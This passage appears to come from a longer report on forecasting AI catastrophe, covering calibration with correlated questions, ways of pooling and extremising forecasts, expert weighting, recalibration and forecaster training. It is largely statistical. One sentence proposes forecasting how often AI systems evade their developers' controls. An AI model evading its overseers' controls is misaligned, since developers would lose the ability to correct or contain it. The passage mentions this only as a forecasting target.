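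Now suppose the forecaster has to give all the probabilities before learning any of the outcomes. Take a set of n events that the forecaster considers exchangeable, which means that they are interchangeable as far as the forecaster knows. Each gets the same probability p, and any two of them have the same correlation, ρ. On average, the forecaster expects a share p of the events to happen. But being well calibrated requires the actual share to be close to p, and how far it is likely to stray depends on its variance:

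Variance of the share = p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

If the events are independent, ρ is zero and the variance approaches zero as the number of events grows. If ρ is above zero, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many events there are. So without feedback, only forecasters who regard exchangeable events as independent can expect a long series of them to show that their forecasts are well calibrated.

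People who doubt their own calibration can't easily meet this condition. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argued that such a person will never see any two events as independent. Dawid's examples of seemingly unrelated quantities include the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. Their only connection is that the same person is estimating both, but if I learn that I greatly underestimated the tower's height, I have some reason to suspect my other estimates as well.

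Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They did not think this invalidated the earlier findings of overconfidence, although nobody had tested whether participants in those studies saw the questions as independent.

### Twenty milestones with one cause

AI forecasts illustrate this problem because one advance can lead to many others. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives each of 20 AI milestones a 10% chance of being reached by December. AI systems will reach all 20 if a new training method works and none if it fails. As far as anyone can know in January, the method has a 10% chance of working.

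The forecaster's judgement is as good as it could be, but by December either 0% or 100% of the milestones given a 10% chance will have been reached. The calibration error will be 0.01 if none are reached and 0.81 if all are, so the expected error is 0.09. If the milestones were independent, the expected error would be 0.0045, one twentieth as large. The 20 forecasts therefore test the forecaster no more reliably than a single forecast would.

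Because milestones can share a cause, a run of misses may be weaker evidence against a forecaster than it looks. Say a forecaster gave each of 20 milestones a 10% chance, a critic says the chance should have been 50%, and all 20 are reached. If the milestones were independent, this result would be about 95 trillion times (5 to the 20th power) as likely under the critic's probabilities as under the forecaster's. If a single common cause determined whether all 20 were reached, it would be only five times as likely.

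It also makes practice less useful. Real milestones are usually neither independent nor perfectly linked, and the variance formula gives a rough idea of how many independent questions they are worth:

Effective number of questions = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If questions have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, 20 of them give a forecaster about as much feedback as three independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Someone who trained on 200 such questions at once might feel very experienced after getting only about three questions' worth of feedback.

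Something like this happened in the XPT, where AI did better than participants expected on all four of the AI benchmarks that could be scored by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters had given the outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000. If they all depended on the general pace of AI progress, it could have been as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters probably underestimated progress in either case, but the four misses are much weaker evidence of this if they share a cause.

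Feedback between forecasts solves much of the problem. If the forecaster learned the outcomes of the 20 milestones one at a time, the first would show whether the training method worked, and the forecaster could then correctly forecast each of the other 19 at 0% or 100%. Anyone who designs calibration training on AI questions should therefore space out the questions' resolution dates and let people see each answer before they make the next forecast.

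### Practice on AI questions that settle sooner

The obvious substitute for feedback on catastrophe forecasts is practice on AI questions that resolve in 6 to 24 months. Sarma and colleagues recommend more support for forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. Their examples of short-term questions include whether an AI system will score above 90% by a given year on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

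Such practice could teach people a lot about AI progress. Forecasters who keep expecting systems to improve more slowly than they do would find out within a couple of years. Checking the answers would also teach them how the tests work and which kinds of evidence predicted the results. In Stone and Opel's art experiment, subject knowledge like this improved discrimination, while feedback on confidence did not.

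But collecting enough feedback would take years. Someone who answers 20 questions every six months would see 200 outcomes in five years. If the questions in each batch have a correlation of 0.3, those outcomes provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, and less if the same surprise affects several batches. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought that reliable feedback might require hundreds of outcomes.

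The calibration of very small probabilities is harder to check. The superforecasters in the XPT gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. We would need about 10,000 independent questions with well-calibrated forecasts of 0.01% before we could expect even one of the events to happen. Practice with chances of 20% or 70% can't replace this feedback, since the volunteers in the IARPA tournaments did well with moderate probabilities but badly when they claimed to be certain.

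Calibration practice can improve estimates of AI catastrophe only if it corrects the errors that distort those estimates. Such an estimate can be split into the chance that very capable AI arrives and the chance that it then causes a disaster. Questions about benchmarks give feedback on the first part but almost none on the second.

A survey of XPT participants after the tournament suggests that superforecasters and experts disagree more about what would happen after AGI arrives than about when it will arrive. Hadshar gives the results for 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and the experts' was 2%, a ninefold difference. When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts at 6%, still a sixfold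 difference. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, and the survey did not cover what people would think if AGI came much sooner. Still, even if practice had brought the two groups to complete agreement about when AGI would arrive, most of their disagreement would probably have remained.

Practice questions could cover more than benchmarks. Forecasters could predict how often AI systems will evade their developers' controls, or whether a safety method will still work on the next generation of models. But it is hard to know which of these questions bear on catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding better questions about AI risk, in which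 experts map how the answers to shorter-term questions would change the forecast of the final outcome.

For example, an expert might put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and name an event with a 20% chance of happening within two years. If the event happens, the expert will raise the 5% to 12%, and if not, lower it to 3.25%. Forecasting this event is more useful practice than forecasting one that wouldn't change the expert's estimate of catastrophe. After two years, though, the expert gets feedback only on the 20%. Nobody can score the 12% or the 3.25%, so the expert's judgement about how the event affects the chance of catastrophe remains untested.

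The best argument for expecting some transfer is that training has helped with new subjects before, in the football study and the IARPA tournaments. Forecasters who have learned to look up similar cases and change their minds in small steps can presumably still do so when the question is about 2100. Practice also costs little compared with the actions governments might take based on these forecasts.

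However, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that the skill people show in tournaments depends on clear-cut questions, which experts carefully write to be scorable, and that real situations are messier. An article in Lawfare notes that standard forecasting methods also become less accurate when questions run several years ahead. Hadshar found limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields like AI or to distant events. In the XPT, people's accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to how high they estimated the long-run risks to be.

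Practice on short-range questions is worthwhile for forecasting what AI will be able to do in the next few years, where forecasters can keep checking whether the practice works. A bad record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to distrust someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because that estimate depends partly on how fast AI improves. But the person may still be badly wrong about what very capable AI would do, so a good record is a much weaker reason to trust their estimate.

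## How aggregation and recalibration reduce error

Aggregation doesn't require anyone to learn from feedback, so people can average forecasts of AI catastrophe now instead of waiting until 2100. The average improves more on a single forecast when the forecasters err in different directions.

### What averaging removes

Suppose n people forecast the dates on which AI systems will pass various tests. Each person's error, in years, has a constant part and a varying part. The constant part, b, is a bias that everyone shares, such as always expecting progress half a year later than it comes. The varying part differs from test to test, with mean zero and variance s². Any two people's varying parts have a correlation of r, because people read the same news and make some of the same mistakes.

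The error of the group's mean forecast is b plus the mean of the n varying parts. To get the variance of that mean, add n variances of s² to n(n − 1) covariances of rs² and divide by n². The result is s²[r + (1 − r)/n], so:

Expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With b = 0.5 and s² = 1, the formula gives:

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
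| 5 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.564 | 1.02 |
| Limit for a very large group | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.02 |

When r is 0.3, averaging 50 forecasts cuts the expected squared error from 1.25 to 0.564, and averaging five achieves most of that reduction. Adding more forecasts cannot reduce the error below 0.55, which is the shared error, b² + rs².

Nobody can detect the shared error from the forecasts alone, because the expected variance among them, s²(1 − r), or 0.7 in this example, does not depend on b. If everyone were five years too late instead of half a year, their forecasts would be just as close together. Forecasters may agree closely because they are right or because they share a mistake, and only the outcomes can show which.

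The correlation also limits how much a bigger group can add. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. As with correlated practice questions, at a correlation of 0.3 even a thousand forecasters are worth no more than 3.3 independent ones.

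Language models' forecasting errors can be highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 settled questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on people in crowds. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that the answer was yes.

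But part of this correlation is unavoidable, because Spiro calculates error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who correctly say 50% before every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. So the correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models share avoidable errors.

A more exact way to measure the benefit of averaging works on each question separately. If y is the outcome (1 or 0), an identity from the 1990s says:

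(mean forecast − y)² = average of (forecast − y)² − average of (forecast − mean forecast)²

Suppose two people forecast 60% and 90% and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their mean forecast of 75% scores 0.0625, which is lower by 0.0225, the variance of the two forecasts. Because variance is never negative, the mean forecast can never score worse than the average member of the group, even when everyone errs in the same direction. It can easily score worse than the best member, as it does here.

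Groups should not seek disagreement for its own sake. If everyone added random noise to their forecasts, the spread would grow, but the average member's error would grow by slightly more. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* by building teams of five forecasts from five language models, using 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the best team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so alike that one could replace the other. The researchers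 chose and scored the best team on the same questions, so the exact figures may not hold on new ones.

### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

The mean is the most common way to average probabilities. The median is the middle forecast. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25, then multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root. Dividing the result by one plus itself converts it back into a probability.

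For forecasts near 50%, the choice hardly matters. For small probabilities, it can matter more than anything the forecasters know:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 30% | 10.3% | 1% | 0.16% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 90% | 30.4% | 1% | 4.3% |

The highest forecast largely determines the mean, while the median does not depend on how extreme the outer forecasts are. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extremes at both ends. In a group of three, one person lowering their forecast from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the group's forecast tenfold, and a single forecast of 0% reduces it to 0%.

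The right rule depends on where the forecasts come from. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked this out for pairs of forecasts in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The mean is correct when each forecast describes a different possible case and only one of the cases applies. Suppose exactly one of the three people in the first row of the table has the right picture of how AI will develop, but nobody knows which. Then there is a one-third chance that the risk is 30%, so the overall risk is at least 10%, however small the other two numbers are. If instead all three have the same picture and differ because of random errors in judging the odds, the geometric mean of odds cancels the errors better, and the 30% forecast should count for less.

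People disagree about AI risk for both reasons, so neither rule is clearly correct. It makes sense to report the results of both rules, along with the individual forecasts.

Tests on everyday questions can't settle which type of average to use either. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from an investment firm's AI lab that runs a language model ten times on each question. On one set of questions, averaging the runs reduced error, but the type of average made almost no difference. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, while the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and a mean without the highest and lowest runs 0.1142.

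### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more calibrated forecasts, including the simple mean, is miscalibrated unless the forecasts are always identical or one of them gets all the weight.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening and two analysts each find a clue about it. Each clue points the right way 80% of the time, and the clues are independent given the outcome. Each analyst then says 80% or 20% and is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their mean is 80%. But each clue multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, and the event happens 94% of the time. The mean is too close to 50% because averaging treats the second clue as a repeat of the first.

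The mean of two calibrated forecasts is underconfident unless the forecasts always agree. If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its variance, so the covariance of the mean with the outcome is the average of the two variances. The variance of the mean is smaller than that average by a quarter of the variance of the difference between the forecasts. The outcome's frequency therefore changes by more than one percentage point, on average, for each point that the mean changes. In the example, the mean rises from 50% to 80%, while the true frequency rises from 50% to 94%. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the degree of underconfidence as exactly twice the forecasters' expected disagreement.

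*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which averaging two calibrated experts' forecasts produces the wrong probability. Over 90 days, one expert gives an event a chance of one third on the first 60 days and two thirds on the last 30. The other says two thirds on the first 30 days and one third on the last 60. If the first expert is calibrated, the event happens on 20 of the first 60 days. If the second is too, it happens on 20 of the first 30. It therefore never happens on the middle 30 days, when both experts say one third. Any average of their forecasts on those days is also one third, but the correct probability is zero.

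All this assumes that the forecasters are calibrated. If they are overconfident, it helps that the mean is less confident. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) showed that averaging probability distributions tends to produce a wider one, which helps explain why averaging works well when the individual distributions are too narrow. For example, if one expert is nearly sure that an AI milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is nearly sure it will arrive between 2035 and 2039, averaging their distributions gives each period about a 50% chance. This forecast is much less confident than either expert's. Averaging the start and end years of their ranges instead gives roughly 2031 to 2035, which is as narrow as the original ranges and consists mostly of years that both experts thought unlikely.

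This correction depends entirely on disagreement among forecasters. Jose and Grushka-Cockayne note that the average stays overconfident when a group's members are overconfident and not very diverse. For such groups, they suggest dropping the moderate forecasts before averaging, which widens the combined range. The more familiar practice of dropping the highest and lowest forecasts narrows it.

### Extremising

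Extremising corrects the caution of averages by pushing the combined probability away from 50%. The usual formula raises the geometric mean of odds to a power d:

Extremised odds = (geometric mean of odds)^d

If d is 1, the pooled odds don't change. For the two analysts who both said 80%, the geometric mean of odds is 4, and setting d to 2 gives the correct odds of 16.

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two reasons why averaged forecasts are too cautious. The first is that each forecaster has only part of the information, and so is more cautious than someone with all of it would be. The second is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone who should say 2% can err upwards by a lot but downwards by only two points, so random errors push the mean towards 50%. This second effect doesn't apply to the median,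 and arguably doesn't apply to the geometric mean of odds, so those need less correction.

The right exponent depends on how much evidence the forecasters share and on how well calibrated each of them is. Tammet and colleagues calculated it for two forecasters and an event that starts at 50%:

| Situation | Correct exponent |
|---|---|
| Separate evidence, both calibrated | 2 |
| The same evidence, both calibrated | 1 |
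| Separate evidence, both state half the log-odds they should | 4 |
| Separate evidence, both state twice the log-odds they should | 1 |

Doubling the log-odds squares the odds, so a forecaster who does this states odds of 16 when 4 would be right. This overconfidence can exactly offset the caution of averaging. Extremising the average, which means raising its odds to a power above 1, would then make a correct answer too extreme. When each forecaster has one shared and one private piece of evidence, the best exponent is about 1.2, but no single exponent is right for every question.

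Researchers fit the exponent to questions whose outcomes are already known. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a formula with one such parameter and applies it to forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. According to the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, the best exponents for those geopolitical questions lay between about 1.2 and 3.9. One reason for scepticism given in the post is that extremising adds a number the analyst is free to choose.

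Alur and colleagues avoided that choice by adopting an exponent of √3, about 1.73, from earlier theoretical work. Applying it to the mean of their ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced. They found that language models hedge and may say 60% when 85% would be right. By their explanation, the exponent mainly corrected this fault in each run, and separate evidence had little to do with the improvement. Superforecasters' forecasts also improved, with a best exponent of 1.72, although Alur and colleagues chose that exponent using the same questions they scored it on.

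### Extremising small probabilities

Most of the improvement in that test came from forecasts of 20 to 40% and 60 to 80%. An exponent of √3 turns 70% into 81%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens. Making forecasts near 0% or 100% more extreme can improve their Brier scores by almost nothing, so this kind of test is weak evidence about whether they should be more extreme.

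Estimates of AI catastrophe are often in that range. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave extinction through AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance and the median expert 3%. Combining these two numbers gives:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.69% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.07% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with an exponent of 1.5 | 0.11% |

An exponent from the lower part of the range for geopolitical questions divides the estimated risk by more than nine. The result is less than a third of the lower of the two estimates, even though nobody involved has learned anything new about AI.

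The formula does this because it moves every probability away from 50%, as if everyone had started at 50% and then found evidence against extinction. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that the correct move is away from the average frequency of such events, and *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) likewise describes it as a move away from a prior probability, the one people would give before seeing their particular evidence. With a prior, the formula becomes:

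Extremised odds = prior odds × (geometric mean of odds ÷ prior odds)^d

The combined estimate from 0.38% and 3%, still with an exponent of 1.5, now depends on the prior:

| Prior probability of extinction through AI | Extremised estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 0.34% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.5% |

If people start at 0.1% and separate pieces of evidence raise their estimates, the combined evidence should raise the estimate further, perhaps above any one person's. The extremised estimates in the table differ by a factor of 30 only because their priors differ. Choosing a prior raises the reference class problem again.

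The XPT's participants spent the tournament trying to persuade one another, so by the end they shared much of their evidence, which calls for an exponent nearer 1 than 1.5 for forecasts of AI risk. The IARPA volunteers were overconfident when they claimed certainty, which also suggests moving very small probabilities up. In favour of 1.5, the superforecasters' best exponent was 1.72, and an economist and a machine learning researcher probably know different things.

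The four settled AI benchmark questions from the XPT are weak evidence for the same conclusion, since they may share a cause. Raising the odds in the superforecasters' forecasts to the power of 1.5 would have increased their errors, lowering their lowest forecast from 2.3% to 0.36% and their highest from 20.1% to 11%.

A proper check of the exponent would require many settled questions with combined forecasts of about 1%. Out of 1,000 such questions, around 11 events would happen if the geometric mean of odds is right, and around one if the extremised figure is right. No one has 1,000 settled questions about AI catastrophes, so an exponent of 1.5 for extinction risk is an assumption, and the indirect evidence tends to count against it.

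### Weighting by past accuracy

The methods so far count every forecaster equally. If some forecasters are much better than others, giving them more weight may help. The best-developed weighting system is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has used it since the late 1980s to combine experts' judgements on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes.

Experts in a Cooke study estimate the unknown quantities that the study is about. They also answer calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being lower. Over 20 calibration questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low value, nine between the low and the middle, nine between the middle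 and the high, and one above the high value.

The analyst then calculates the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these targets by as much as this expert did. For someone with five true values in each of the four intervals, this probability is about 1 in 7,000. The expert's weight is this probability multiplied by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose probability is below a cutoff get no weight.

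Results from 33 studies completed after 2006 are strong evidence against trusting experts without checking their calibration. Of the 320 experts, 227 were so far off that a well-calibrated person would do as badly less than 5% of the time. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert who passed this test. Cooke's weights gave the best overall score in 26 of the 33 studies, equal weights in three, and averaging the experts' low, middle and high values in four.

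That comparison favours Cooke's weights, because the analysts set the weights and scored them on the same questions. A fairer test uses some of the calibration questions, often 80%, to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecast. Cooke's weights still beat equal weights in such tests, but their calibration got worse.

These tests still leave room for doubt. Analysts must split a study's limited calibration questions between setting the weights and testing them, so either the weights are poor or the test is weak. A few lucky or unlucky answers can also change an expert's weight a thousandfold, so a single expert may end up with nearly all the weight, which leaves little averaging. Nearly all the data come from people who practise the method. The questions that matter to the client rarely have answers in time to be part of the test.

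Cooke's approach offers two lessons for choosing experts on AI. In an early study, experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their own field, so those scores are no basis for weighting experts' judgments. Experts are also poor judges of one another. In the few studies that asked them to rate their colleagues, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance.

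With language models, researchers can test learned weights on far more questions. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 model forecasters into 16 groups, with the models in each group sharing more than 1,000 questions. Using weights learned on separate data, they tested whether two weaker models combined could match the strongest model in their group. At least one pair did so in 11 of the 16 groups, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so luck may explain some of these results. Adding more models did not reliably improve the forecasts.

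The weights used by Peng and colleagues mix the models and, because they need not add up to one, can also stretch or shrink the combined forecast. Peng and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate these two effects and found that correcting each model individually did not generally explain the gains. So at least part of the benefit came from the models making different mistakes.

### Recalibrating one forecaster

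Recalibration corrects one forecaster individually, so it works without a crowd. A 1976 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues describes an early version by Shuford and Brown, in which the correcting formula was a straight line fitted to the person's past results. Comparing the person's scores before and after correction separates the loss due to poor calibration, which the correction removes, from the loss due to lack of knowledge, which remains. Dev, the overconfident forecaster in the earlier example, has a Brier score of 0.18, of which 0.0325 comes from poor calibration and 0.1475 from lack of knowledge.

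A common modern version, Platt scaling, raises a forecaster's odds to a power and may also multiply them by a constant. Alur and colleagues point out that its simplest form is the same calculation as extremising, except that it can start from a single forecast. An exponent above 1 corrects hedging, and one below 1 corrects overconfidence. Suppose that only 75% of the claims an expert puts at 90% come true, and 25% of those the expert puts at 10%. The odds should be 3 instead of 9 in the first case and 1/3 instead of 1/9 in the second, so the right exponent is 0.5.

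That exponent also turns a forecast of 1% into 9%. Recalibrating an overconfident expert can raise a small risk as much as extremising can lower it, and both apply a correction learned from moderate probabilities to a very small one. An expert whose forecasts are too extreme at 10% may be well calibrated at 1%, or much worse calibrated.

Corrections also help less when they are applied to new kinds of questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to questions like those they scored it on, the Brier score fell from 0.1140 to 0.1071. When they fitted it to a different collection of questions, the score fell only to 0.1104. A more flexible method, which can adjust forecasts in any way that never ranks a lower forecast above a higher one, reached 0.1097 when fitted to similar questions but only 0.1134 when fitted to the different collection, losing nearly all of its benefit.

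The formula at the start of this section shows how much recalibration and averaging each reduce error. One forecaster with a bias of half a year had an expected squared error of 1.25. If the analyst learns the bias from past results and subtracts it, the error falls to 1. Averaging 50 forecasters without correcting the bias reduces the error to 0.564, and doing both reduces it to 0.314. Most of the remaining error comes from mistakes that the forecasters share but that change from question to question, so neither method can remove them.

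The methods also need very different data:

| Method | Data needed | Effect on scatter | Effect on overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, median or geometric mean of odds | Several forecasts of the same question | Cancels the part that forecasters don't share | The mean reduces it if forecasters disagree |
| Extremising | Several forecasts, a prior, and settled questions for fitting the exponent | None beyond the averaging | Makes it worse, since the method corrects underconfidence |
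| Cooke's weights | Each expert's ranges for settled questions in the field | Cancels less if a few experts get most of the weight | Reduces it by giving overconfident experts little or no weight |
| Recalibration | One forecaster's record on similar settled questions | None | Corrects it, if the new questions resemble the old |

Analysts can try all four methods on forecasts of AI capability and check the results, because a growing number of those questions have resolved. No questions about AI catastrophe have resolved, so only the simple averages can be used there. Because these averages don't use past outcomes, they can't show how much error the forecasters share.

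## Whether training and aggregation do the same work

An organisation can both train its forecasters and average their forecasts. Whether it should pay for both depends on which errors each method removes. A group that already averages will gain little from training if both methods remove the same errors, but dropping training will make its forecasts worse if they remove different ones.

### Training and teamwork in one experiment

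The Good Judgment Project tested several combinations of methods during the IARPA tournaments. In the first year, it randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). Three groups had no training, three had about 45 minutes of training in probability, and three had about 45 minutes of training in imagining alternative futures. Within each set of three, people in one group worked alone, people in another worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and people in the third worked in online teams of up to 25, sharing news and criticising one another's reasoning.

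Team members still made their own forecasts, and the researchers scored each person individually. The experiment therefore shows how teamwork changes individual forecasts before anyone averages them.

In the second year, the researchers kept only the probability training and compared people working alone with people in teams. They also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into the first five superforecaster teams. The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for all outcomes, so their scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those elsewhere in this text.

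| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| In a team, trained in probability | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Superforecaster teams | – | 0.19 |

In the first year, training lowered the score by 0.04 and teamwork by 0.07. People who had both scored 0.10 lower, almost the sum of the two effects. The second year was similar, with reductions of 0.03 and 0.07 separately and 0.11 together. But in the last week before a question closed that year, teams scored 0.16 with or without training. Across the whole second year, untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else, which suggests that having either training or teamwork helps more than adding the other.

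Seeing other people's forecasts gave only part of the benefit of working in a team. In the first year, untrained people who saw the spread of forecasts but couldn't discuss them scored 0.39, where lower is better, close to the 0.40 of those who saw nothing. Trained people benefited more, scoring 0.34 if they saw the spread and 0.36 if they didn't. Teams that exchanged news and arguments did better than both groups, with or without training.

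The label "training alone" is also misleading, because the course taught averaging. A trained forecaster working alone may therefore have submitted a number that was already an average.

The project then used an algorithm to combine its volunteers' forecasts. The algorithm gave some people more weight than others, favoured recent forecasts and pushed the combined probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Mellers and colleagues credit the combination of psychological and statistical methods for the project's wins in both years. Their experiment doesn't show how far training and teamwork had already reduced the errors that the algorithm corrects, and finding out would require a way to separate the errors.

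### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a statistical model called BIN for this purpose in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They explain its three parts with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and people forecast the chance of two heads, which is 25%.

A forecaster predicting whether two coin tosses will both land on heads will say 50% after learning that the first was heads and 0% after learning that it was tails. These forecasts vary from round to round, but the variation tracks the outcome, so it reflects information. If the forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands on heads 60% of the time, the forecasts become 60% and 0%. Their average is 30%, which is too high, and this error is bias. If the forecaster instead unknowingly learns the result of an unrelated toss, the forecasts still vary between 50% and 0%, but this variation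 is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

For real questions, the model assumes an unobserved quantity, Z*, that adds up everything pushing for or against an event. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z. Both quantities follow normal distributions, and Z* has a variance of 1. Then:

Bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

Information = covariance of Z and Z*

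Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Researchers observe only the stated probabilities and the outcomes. To infer Z from these, they assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew would correct for them, and researchers could not then tell the three parts apart. They estimate the parts for two groups at once, such as trained and untrained people, from both groups' forecasts of the same questions.

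Next, they calculate how the expected Brier score changes when they replace the untrained group's bias, information and noise with the trained group's, one at a time. The answer depends on the order of the replacements, so they average over all six possible orders. Satopää and colleagues applied this to forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known. They phrased every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Each number below is a reduction in error as a percentage of the comparison group's expected Brier score:

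| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters, compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction accounts for almost 90% of the estimated gain from training people who worked alone, and for about half of both the gain from teamwork and the superforecasters' advantage. The first figure surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to remove biases. They suspect the training gave people a finer sense of what probabilities mean. Someone who understands that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, while 90% means only 9 to 1, will probably use the two numbers more consistently.

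These results are compatible with earlier findings that the training improved discrimination, because less noise can make people better at telling likely events from unlikely ones even if they learn nothing new about the world. When someone's forecasts vary at random, some unlikely events get high probabilities and some likely ones get low probabilities. Reducing the noise puts more events in the right order.

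The model also uses "noise" more broadly than usual, to include overconfidence, because overconfident forecasts vary more than the outcomes justify. So the finding that training reduces noise is partly the old finding that it reduces overconfidence. The estimates are also approximate. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.08, about 43% lower than the trained teams' 0.14, but the model accounts for a reduction of only 33%. People were not randomly assigned to be superforecasters, and superforecasters worked much harder than others, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

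### How much the gains overlap

Averaging also reduces noise, so its gains overlap with those from training. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) used the BIN model to analyse averages of forecasts from the same tournament. Averaging the probabilities of untrained people who worked alone improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Lower noise improved the score by about 0.07, but averaging also pulled forecasts towards 50% and lost some information, which worsened it by about 0.02. Training had improved the score of people working alone by only about 0.02, from 0.21 to 0.19.

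The formula for averaging errors gives a rough idea of how much training still adds once a group averages. Suppose that any two forecasters' noise has a correlation of r, and that training reduces everyone's noise by the same proportion without changing r. When n people average their forecasts:

Share of training's noise reduction that remains = r + (1 − r)/n

| Forecasters averaged | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
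|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 28% | 44% |
| 50 | 12% | 31% |

If the correlation is between 0.1 and 0.3, averaging across a group of 50 would remove roughly 70 to 90% of that noise even without training. Training helps a panel of five more, and it helps most when someone has to rely on a single expert. It may also help more than these figures suggest, because a course that teaches everyone to avoid extreme numbers can correct overconfidence they all share, which averaging can't.

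The tournament data show a similar overlap between averaging and teamwork. When Satopää and colleagues built crowds of ten from people who worked alone and people from the same team, averaging removed less noise from crowds with more team members, whose forecasts had less noise to begin with.

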